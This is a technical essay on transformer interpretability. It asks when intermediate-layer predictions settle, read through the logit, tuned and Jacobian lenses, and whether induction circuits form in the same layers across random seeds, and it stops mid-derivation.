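# When transformer layers settle on a prediction, and whether retraining puts the same circuit in the same layer

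## Layers, predictions and circuits in a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model processes the text through a stack of layers, which share one design but each have their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A small research model may have two layers, while GPT-3 has 96.

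Interpretability researchers often explain a transformer's behaviour by saying what a particular layer does. Such explanations raise two questions. The first is whether the provisional next-token predictions that researchers can read after every layer approach the final prediction in a consistent order. The second is whether a given mechanism forms in the same layer when someone retrains the model from a different random start.

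### One position, from embedding to probabilities

In a decoder-only transformer, the kind behind GPT-3, each position in the text draws only on itself and on earlier positions, and yields a prediction for the token that comes next. Consider the last position of a text. The model first replaces the token there with its *embedding*, a learned vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector, $h_0$, is the starting value of a running total, and each layer makes two additions to it. The attention part of layer $\ell$ brings in information from earlier positions and adds a vector $a_\ell$. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time) takes the updated total and adds a vector $m_\ell$:

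$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the *residual stream*. Each position has its own stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe current models with the same sum. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have newer kinds of attention and MLP, but these still add their outputs to a stream.

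After the last layer, $L$, a final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The *unembedding*, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, then turns it into one score per token. These scores are the *logits* $z$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$z = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three does not change the probabilities.

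### Why a prediction is available before the last layer

No layer changes the length of the vector. The stream after layer 3 has the same $d$ entries as the stream after layer 30, so the unembedding accepts either. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make the point by writing the final logits in terms of the stream after an arbitrary layer $\ell$:

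$$z = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)\Big).$$

The sum contains everything the later layers contribute. Setting it to zero leaves $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$. Softmax turns this into a complete distribution over next tokens, called an *intermediate prediction*. This way of reading an intermediate prediction is called the logit lens.

A model with no layers shows where the sequence of predictions starts. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so it can only learn which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues point out that every transformer has this direct path from embedding to unembedding. In larger models, the path seems to help with pairs of tokens that general grammar rules don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

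The equation holds for pre-LayerNorm models, in which each layer normalises a copy of its input rather than the stream itself. Belrose and colleagues note that this design is by far the more common one among leading models. Even in these models, the sum guarantees only that an early reading is possible, and the reading may still be poor. The training loss depends only on the final output, so a layer can place information in the stream that serves later layers but has little effect on the logits. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves room for such information. They also saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase what earlier layers wrote. An intermediate prediction that looks wrong may therefore come from a stream that already holds the right answer in another form.

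### Attention heads and the induction circuit

The attention part of a layer consists of several *attention heads*, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. A head moves information between positions. From the stream at each position it computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each by a learned matrix. The match between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $s$ sets how much position $t$ takes from position $s$:

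$$\alpha_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_{s \le t}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s,$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Researchers say that position $t$ *attends* to $s$ when the weight $\alpha_{t,s}$ is large. Queries and keys decide where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices decide what information moves.

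A *circuit* is a set of such components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a part of the model's computational graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without MLPs. It continues repeated text by raising the probability of B after "A B ... A".

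Suppose token A is at positions 1 and 9, and token B is at position 2. A *previous-token head* in some layer $i$ attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2, it adds information about A to the stream, which then encodes both the current token, B, and the preceding token, A. In a later layer $j$, the *induction head* forms a query at position 9 from the current token, A. Its keys encode preceding tokens, so the query matches the key at position 2 and the head attends there. It then copies B from position 2 into the stream at position 9, in a direction that the unembedding converts into a higher logit for B.

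The procedure works for any tokens A and B, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by a test on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. On real text, the same behaviour can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" precedes "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models did worse on "Potter" after acquiring induction heads, because they predicted "Dursley" again.

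The induction head has to sit in a later layer than the previous-token head. All heads in a layer compute their queries, keys and values from the same input, the residual stream as the previous layer left it. If both heads sat in layer 1, the induction head's key at position 2 would come from the embedding of B alone and contain no information about A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly explains that B and the second A share no information until an earlier layer supplies it.

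Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads. The researchers then let each head mix the key at every position with the key one position back, in a learned proportion, which replaces the previous-token head and removes the need for an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired the sharp improvement in using earlier context that deeper models show, and models with two or more layers acquired it sooner.

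The requirement fixes only the order of the layers. A 12-layer model has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and an induction circuit could in principle occupy any of them. A model can also have induction heads in more than one layer. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found one head in layer 21 that copied text literally and one in layer 7 that also linked words across English, French and German. Both passed the random-token test.

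The circuit's location also affects the intermediate predictions. In the idealised example, the previous-token head writes its useful output at position 2, so it does not affect the prediction read at position 9 until the induction head acts at layer $j$ and raises the logit of B. If retraining moved the induction head from layer 5 to layer 8, the prediction of B would appear three layers later, unless another component already favoured B.

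Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 can also produce this behaviour in another way. In their account, an earlier head at position 9 attends to the previous A and copies its *position* rather than its identity. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, B. This version also needs two layers, but its earlier head is not a previous-token head, so whether it counts as the same circuit depends on how "the same" is defined.

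### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters by removing it from the trained model and measuring how much worse the model performs. This is called *ablation*, and its simplest form replaces the component's output with zeros. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, while zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. A model of 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so something else in it could do some of the task.

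Ablating some heads can also reveal what the remaining heads do. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) removed the heads that copy individual tokens, and the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. The researchers traced the paraphrasing to a separate set of heads that copy whole words or phrases by meaning.

Ablating attention heads one at a time can miss heads that are able to perform a computation. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer attention-only model trained to label images from labelled examples in its input, which reached 99.99 per cent accuracy. Removing any one of the eight heads in the second layer, except the strongest, had almost no effect. Accuracy was still about 98 per cent after removing only the strongest head, and also after removing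 the other seven together. Single removals alone would have suggested that those seven heads did nothing, although together they could nearly replace the eighth. This also matters when comparing trained models, because a head may perform the computation in one of them even if removing it has no effect.

Singh and colleagues also used ablation to separate what a head does directly from what it does through later heads. When they deleted the first layer's outputs but kept the second layer's attention weights and values unchanged, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. So by the end of training, the first layer contributed almost entirely through its input to the second, as the account of the induction circuit implies.

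### What a random seed changes

Training begins from random weights and presents the data in a random order. A *random seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator, and a *training run* is one training of an architecture from one seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of models for studying the effect of the seed. It contains ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each run lasts 143,000 optimisation steps. Runs of the same size share the same architecture, body of text, training settings and code. The seed changes the initial weights and the make-up of the batches, the groups of text sequences that the model processes at each step. Because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, two runs use the same documents cut and combined differently. For the 160-million-parameter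 model, the collection also includes runs that vary only the initial weights or only the batches, so that researchers can separate the two effects.

Average performance was mostly stable across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, which had sudden jumps in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Individual answers varied more. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs at the end of training was about 0.5 as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement at chance level. Runs with similar scores can thus give many different answers, and neither average performance nor kappa shows what each layer does.

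Retraining a transformer with a new random seed does not change the constraints its architecture imposes. An induction circuit built on a previous-token head always needs two layers, with the previous-token head in the earlier one. Which two layers the circuit occupies may differ between runs, and a single run cannot show by how much. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models, but with only one training run for each.

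### Depth and training time

The literature uses "converge" for two different processes. Belrose and colleagues use it for a change across layers within one forward pass (a single computation from input text to output probabilities), where the weights are fixed and the intermediate predictions tend to approach the final distribution through successive layers. Van der Wal and colleagues use it for a change over training, where every optimisation step updates the weights and their measures of language ability level off after roughly 10,000 steps.

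Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which was 1 to 2 per cent of the way through for their large models. Once formed, an induction head acts at its own layer in every forward pass. That layer may be early or late in the stack, even if the head formed early in training.

Training time and layer depth may be related. Belrose and colleagues report that examples that take many training steps to learn also tend to be ones the model classifies correctly only in later layers. This correlation across examples does not show whether a circuit that forms late in training also sits in a late layer.

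Both opening questions concern models at the end of training. To test whether predictions settle in a consistent order, researchers hold the weights fixed and compare layers across many tokens and texts. To test whether a circuit returns to the same layer, they train the same architecture on the same text with different seeds and compare the finished models.

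## How a prediction is read from an intermediate layer

With the logit lens, the intermediate prediction after layer $\ell$ is

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The method needs no training, and after the last layer it returns the model's actual output distribution, $p$. Any claim about the order in which predictions settle depends on whether $q_\ell$ accurately represents the prediction at layer $\ell$.

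### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

The method comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post applies it to a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, a stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its plots cover short passages, among them part of the abstract of the paper on GPT-3. They compare each layer with the last in three ways: by the top-ranked token, by the layer's rank for the token that finally comes top, and by KL divergence,

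$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. If $p$ gives three tokens 67, 24 and 9 per cent and $q_\ell$ gives them a third each, the divergence is about 0.39 bits. Swapping $p$ and $q_\ell$ gives about 0.45 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Nostalgebraist added this caution after a reader's comment, because it is easy to mistake a smoothly falling curve for steady progress along a path.

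On all three measures, the intermediate predictions approached the final one gradually, and often came close to it well before the last layer. Some of the earliest layers gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though some passages skipped a stage. The final top token usually ranked high by the middle layers. The model's final prediction could still be wrong. After "model with 175", the top token was "million" in some layers and a comma in later ones, but the real text continued with "billion".

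GPT-2 settled on copied words later. In one example, "plasma" appeared early in the passage, and the repeated phrase before the last position made it the obvious next word. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. In another passage, which repeated itself many times, the repetition affected predictions only in the upper half of the network. A late induction head would produce this pattern, although nostalgebraist did not test for one.

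The claim that predictions converge in order originated in this post. Belrose and colleagues later described the finding as roughly monotonic convergence. As evidence, the post gives plots of individual passages but no averages over a large body of text.

Nostalgebraist also explained why the lens might not work on another model. A transformer could rotate its stream by an arbitrary amount at every layer and still compute the same output, but the unembedding would then turn every intermediate stream into nonsense. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the coordinates unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few large ones. Both are reasons to expect shared coordinates, but they do not guarantee them.

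### Bias and repeated input tokens

The logit lens works much less well on several other models. On a sample passage, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. Nostalgebraist had already tried to fix the method for GPT-Neo models by running the stream through the model's last layer before unembedding it, but this helped only partly. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the *input* token in more than half the layers. Taken at face value, these outputs predict that most words will appear twice in a row. In GPT-2, by contrast, the early layers almost never looked like the input.

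Belrose and colleagues also measured the logit lens's systematic bias. They averaged the final distribution over all positions in a dataset to get $\bar p$, averaged the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$ to get $\bar q_\ell$, and computed $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell)$. A lens is unbiased if its average probability for each token matches the final layer's, even if it is wrong at individual positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

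A bias of this size affects how one reads a convergence curve. The average KL divergence over individual positions is never smaller than the divergence between the averaged distributions. With a bias of 5 bits, the average divergence from the final prediction must be at least 5 bits, whatever the layer encodes about the text. If the bias fades in later layers, the curve falls, and part of the fall is unrelated to evidence from the text. Belrose and colleagues make the related point that a rational forecaster's predictions should not move in a direction an observer could foresee, but anyone who knows the lens's bias can foresee which tokens will gain probability later.

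They give two reasons for the failures. First, the logit lens replaces the later layers' contributions with zero, but their average may be large, and the model may rely on it as a constant. Second, the residual stream's coordinates drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with such high variance that they dominate the stream's statistics. Even when those dimensions are excluded, the statistics of two layers differ more the further apart the layers are.

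### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems. Before the unembedding, it applies an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector:

$$q^{\text{tuned}}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$, which can rotate and rescale the stream into the last layer's coordinates, and its own vector $b_\ell$, which can substitute for the later layers' average contribution. Training leaves the transformer unchanged and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q^{\text{tuned}}_\ell)$. The target $p$ is the model's own final distribution, not the token that came next in the text.

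Belrose and colleagues started each map at the identity, which reproduces the logit lens, and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. They compared the two lenses by perplexity, a measure of how well a distribution predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. On Pythia models of several sizes and on GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its perplexity curves varied less between models. Perplexity tended to fall with each layer. The tuned lens also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so gradual convergence is not limited to GPT-2. These curves are averages, however, so some individual predictions may move away from the final one even when the average falls at every layer.

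Belrose and colleagues also found evidence of gradual improvement without using a lens. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared the vector that each layer adds to the stream with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At every layer, the cosine similarity between the two was negative at least 95 per cent of the time. It never exceeded 0.05 in size, but was still far stronger than chance. To a first approximation, each layer therefore moves the stream slightly towards a lower loss.

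Two further experiments tested whether the tuned lens reads the same features that the model uses. In the first, the researchers found the directions in the stream whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed them inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In the second, they replaced the ten most important directions with values from another text and compared the changes in the lens's output with those in the model's. In Pythia 160M, the changes agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and agreement rose with depth.

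These checks show that the tuned lens relies on information that matters to the later layers, but not that the model has already turned this information into a prediction. A direction that encodes "the answer is a colour" could pass both checks long before any layer has computed which colour it is.

### A change of coordinates or an early answer

The main objection to the tuned lens is that its correction might compute part of the prediction itself. If layer 10 already encodes "Paris" as the next token, but in a direction that the unembedding does not map to "Paris", a fixed change of coordinates reveals a prediction the model has already made. But layer 10 might encode only that the text is about France and that the next token should be a capital, with a later layer retrieving "Paris". During training, the lens can learn that the France direction should raise the logits of "Paris", "French"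 and "euro", and that the capital-city direction should raise those of "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo". "Paris" receives both increases and gets the highest logit, so the lens shows an answer at layer 10 that the model computes later.

Belrose and colleagues defend the lens by arguing that training it on the model's own output does not reward it for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) makes the stronger claim that this guarantees the lens cannot add information the model has not computed. That is a good reason to train the lens on the model's output rather than the true next token. But the output includes the work of every layer, so the guarantee covers only the model as a whole. A lens at layer 10 could still anticipate what layer 30 will do.

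However, an affine map can anticipate only some computations. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes attention heads whose output points towards the answer only after a later MLP transforms it. These heads score low with both the tuned lens and the direct reading, because no single affine map reproduces the MLP's nonlinear step.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* used text generated by hidden Markov models, simple random processes for which the correct next-token probabilities are known. The tuned lens was closest to those probabilities at early to middle layers, where it was more accurate than the model's final output. This is hard to explain if the lens only forecasts the output, because a forecast should tend to inherit the output's errors, although a rough one might smooth some of them away. It also means that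 an intermediate prediction can be far from the final one because it is better.

Another way to test the objection is to give the lens fewer parameters. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) did this with small transformers, some of which ran the same layers repeatedly. In the one training run tested, cutting the lens from 37,056 to 6,336 parameters per depth reduced the information it recovered by at most 2.1 bits for any attribute. The smaller lens therefore recovered comparable information, though a loss of 2.1 bits may be large for a simple attribute. In 11-layer models that did not repeat layers, the uncorrected readout always became informative later than the trained lens.

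The logit lens therefore finds the layer from which the answer is available in the model's output coordinates, while the tuned lens finds the layer, usually earlier, from which an affine map can predict the answer. If a researcher reports a depth from the tuned lens alone, the model may have computed the answer in a later layer.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal for interpretability research, published a lens that avoids training on the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how a small change to each entry of the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes each entry of the final stream at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers average this matrix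 over positions and about a thousand text sequences:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Because the average includes later positions, a high-ranking token is one that the residual stream makes the model more likely to produce, either as the next token or later.

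The paper gives the strongest evidence so far that the tuned lens can show an answer before the model has reached it. On a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can answer with "red" only after identifying Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" but gave word fragments below layer 58 (layers are numbered by percentage of depth). The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. On similar prompts, swapping one intermediate concept for another took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which indicates that the intermediate step comes first.

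In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the fixed vector $b_\ell$. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the two lenses gave almost identical readings at these layers. Because this vector is the same for every text, adding it can remove bias but gives no information about what a layer has computed for a particular sentence. It could also favour common tokens, which matters for claims about when rare ones emerge.

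The Jacobian lens is a poor replacement for the logit lens or the tuned lens when measuring convergence. Through most of the network, its predictions had the highest KL divergence from the model's next-token distribution, while the tuned lens had the lowest at every depth. However, on six sets of prompts with a known but unstated intermediate step, the Jacobian lens recovered that step most reliably, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens.

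The Jacobian lens changes the interpretation of a convergence curve. Nostalgebraist described successive layers as refining a guess about the next token. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top token across a range of layers, and the rest of the word replaced it only in the final ones. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated $(4+17)\times 2+7$, the lens's top-ranked number changed from 21 to 42 to 49 across successive layers, following the steps of the calculation. A measure that compares each layer with the final token would count 21 and 42 as wrong predictions.

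Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the first third of the network lacks such content or whether their lens cannot read it. The averaged Jacobian relates each layer to the final layer, and the early layers are furthest from it. *U-Space* (2026) describes a modified lens, the R-Lens, that reads earlier layers with less noise, which suggests that some of the noise comes from the method.

Researchers have replicated several older lens results on models from 2025. In Sonnet 4.5, all three lenses converged on the next token in the last few layers, and the logit lens again degraded in early ones. Outside researchers cannot inspect that model's weights, but a community article, *J-Space* (2026), reports results from two of the lenses on the open model Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. On a prompt that mentioned an animal that spins webs, "spiders" led the Jacobian lens's readings at layers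 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. This matches the pattern in Sonnet 4.5, but it comes from a single prompt.

The tuned lens has not kept its advantage in every setting. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained tuned lenses for Qwen, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia models. On geography questions, the tuned lens raised a readability score from 0.002 to 0.576 at layer 27 of the Qwen model and from 0.260 to 0.698 at layer 22 of Gemma, but it did not fix the reading at Gemma's final layer. *LatentLens* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. At positions holding image content, the tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one of four models and did worse in the other three.

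### Readable and used

A token is *readable* at layer $k$ if a given lens ranks it above some threshold at that layer. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which applied the logit and Jacobian lenses to open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, used a generous threshold. It counted a token as present if it ranked in the top 100 in vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens, then subtracted the rate for a control word. Readability shows that the stream at layer $k$ contains enough information for that lens to produce the token. The stream carries forward what every earlier layer added, so readability does not show that layer $k$ added the information. It also does not show that any later layer uses it.

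A model *uses* information if changing that information changes what the model does, so a test of use requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish without naming the language. "Spanish" was readable in all four tasks: naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, continuing the passage, and detecting a switch to another language. When the researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one, the model named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The model therefore used the readable word in the first two tasks, but the word had no detectable role in the other two. Results were similar across eight passages.

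The same paper also has an opposite case, in which the Jacobian lens missed information the model evidently had, except when the task required the model to report it. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens's readings, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the model was asked for the count directly, numbers became readable, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

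*Function vectors*, which make a model carry out a task when researchers add them to its stream, provide further examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found function vectors that worked even though a lens could not read the answers from them. A tuned lens made readability slightly worse in four of six models. In the model where it helped most, over 94 per cent of the tokens it returned were still unrelated to the correct answer. The paper treats this as strong evidence against a hidden change of coordinates, because its tuned lens was deliberately simple and could only rescale each coordinate separately. That reasoning seems backwards. Such a lens cannot rotate the stream, so its failure does not rule out an answer stored in rotated coordinates.

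The layer where a lens reads the answer best can be the wrong place to intervene. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compared that layer, for both the logit lens and the tuned lens, with the layer where adding a vector changed Gemma-2-2B's output most. The logit lens's layer was the best place to add the vector, or nearly as good, for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens's layer was for only one. On analogies, adding the vector had the most effect at layer 24, which was also where the logit lens read the answer best. The tuned lens read it best at layer 21, where adding the vector had only 8 per cent of the effect it had at layer 24. According to the paper, this is because the model processes the added vector through its own normalisation and unembedding, without the tuned lens's correction.

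## What it means for a prediction to settle, and to settle in order

Intermediate predictions can change several times before the last layer, so the layer at which a prediction settles depends on the criterion. Take an invented model with six layers whose final top token is C:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | A | B | C | B | C | C |
| KL divergence from the final prediction (bits) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

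### Three criteria

The loosest criterion is first appearance, the first layer whose top token is the final one. In the example this is layer 3, although B returns to the top at layer 4. A *saturation event* requires the top token to stay the same from that layer up to the output, which happens at layer 5. If $v_\ell$ is the top token after layer $\ell$, the two criteria are

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : v_\ell = v_L\}, \qquad \ell_{\text{sat}} = \min\{\ell : v_{\ell'} = v_L \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}.$$

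The saturation event comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), who studied how MLPs change the ranking of tokens, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. In their illustration, one MLP moves "dog" from third place to first, where it stays until the last layer. From 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text, they collected 1,184 such events in a 16-layer model and 1,579 in a 24-layer GPT-2, counting only those caused by an MLP before the last layer. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) had already used a criterion of the same form, called prediction depth. It classifies an input at every layer by its nearest neighbours in the training set. Prediction depth is the first layer from which all these classifications match the network's final one.

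Another criterion uses the whole distribution instead of the top token. If $D_\ell$ is the divergence between the final prediction and the one at layer $\ell$, the prediction settles when $D_\ell$ falls to a threshold $\varepsilon$ or below and stays there:

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \min\{\ell : D_{\ell'} \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}.$$

With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the example settles at layer 5. With 0.2 bits it settles at layer 6, and with 2 bits it settles at layer 3, even though B ranks highest at layer 4. A settling depth of this kind therefore means little without its threshold. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each architecture, so a difference in depth between two architectures could come partly from the thresholds.

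Not every published "settling depth" requires the prediction to stay settled. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL divergence. They record the first layer at which the lowest divergence so far meets a threshold of 0.5, which they use for every model. Because this running minimum never rises, the rule ignores any later move away from the final prediction, although they describe it as strict. With a threshold of 1.5 bits, the same rule gives layer 3 for the KL values above, whereas requiring the divergence to stay below 1.5 bits gives layer 5.

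An intermediate prediction can also have the right top token but a large divergence from the final prediction, or the reverse. Suppose only two tokens have any probability, and the final prediction gives them 90 and 10 per cent. An intermediate prediction of 51 and 49 per cent has the right token on top but is still 0.51 bits away. If the final prediction is instead 51 and 49 per cent, an intermediate prediction of 49 and 51 per cent has the wrong token on top but is only about 0.001 bits away.

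The last layer's reading is the model's output, so every prediction has settled by that layer under all three criteria, even in a model with random weights. The only informative things are how early the prediction gets close to the output and whether it moves away again. In the example, it moves away at layer 4, where the divergence rises from 1.2 to 1.6 bits.

### Four claims about order

Researchers who write that transformers settle "in order" may mean any of four things. The first is that the intermediate prediction gets closer to the final one at every layer. The second is that some kinds of token settle in earlier layers than others, for example grammatical words before names. The third is that, at a single position, the model settles on its top token first, then its second choice, then its third. The fourth is that, during training, lower layers stop changing after fewer steps than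 higher ones.

None of these implies the others. A model's intermediate predictions could steadily approach its final one even if the third-ranked candidate settled before the first. They could also converge smoothly even if all the layers stopped changing at the same training step.

The evidence that layers approach the final prediction steadily consists mostly of averages, and it now covers more models than Belrose and colleagues tested. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, found that the average KL divergence from the final prediction fell gradually with depth in two recent open models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same general pattern in language models trained on protein sequences, where the share of positions whose top token matched the final one also rose with depth. In *Tracing Representation Progression*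 (2024), the cosine similarity between a layer's state and the final state closely tracked the accuracy of predictions read from that layer. Higher similarity also went with more saturation events in early layers.

Such an average can hide a reversal. Suppose a second prediction in the six-layer model has divergences of 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0 bits. Averaging these with the first prediction's divergences gives 4.5, 3.55, 2.1, 1.3, 0.4 and 0 bits. The average falls at every layer, although the first prediction's divergence rises at layer 4.

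### Which layers stop changing first during training

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) studied the order in which layers settle during training in two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a residual network. They recorded each layer's responses to a fixed set of images partway through training and again at the end. To compare the two sets of responses, they kept the directions that explained 99 per cent of the variance in each, found the linear combinations that matched best between them, and averaged the correlations. Layers closer to the input reached their final form earlier, except for the very top layers. They then trained networks in which they stopped updating the lower layers one after another. This saved computation, and the networks also did better on new images.

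Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, found a similar order in transformers. In Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they compared what each attention part and MLP added to the residual stream at successive points in training with what it added at the end. At every size, earlier layers came close to their final outputs sooner than later layers did. Larger models also stabilised faster. After 20 per cent of training, the average similarity to the final outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for the attention parts in the largest model, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest.

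Some of this order arises because a network computes from lower layers to higher ones. If training changes the weights of layer 2, every later layer receives a different input and may give a different output, even if its own weights stay the same. Changing layer 10 does not affect layer 2's output on the same text. The outputs of higher layers can therefore keep changing for longer even if those layers don't learn later. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared each model only with its own last checkpoint, so their result does not show whether a second training run would put the same computation in the same layer.

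### How much convergence addition alone produces

Each intermediate state of the residual stream is part of the sum that makes up the final state, so some similarity between the intermediate and final states is inevitable. The following baseline, which is not from the literature, gives an idea of how much similarity to expect.

Suppose that each of $L$ layers adds a vector $u_k$ of the same length $c$, that all these vectors are at right angles to one another, and that the initial embedding is small enough to ignore. The state after layer $\ell$ is $h_\ell = u_1 + \dots + u_\ell$. Its dot product with the final state is $\ell c^2$, because only the $\ell$ shared updates contribute. The two states have lengths $c\sqrt{\ell}$ and $c\sqrt{L}$, so

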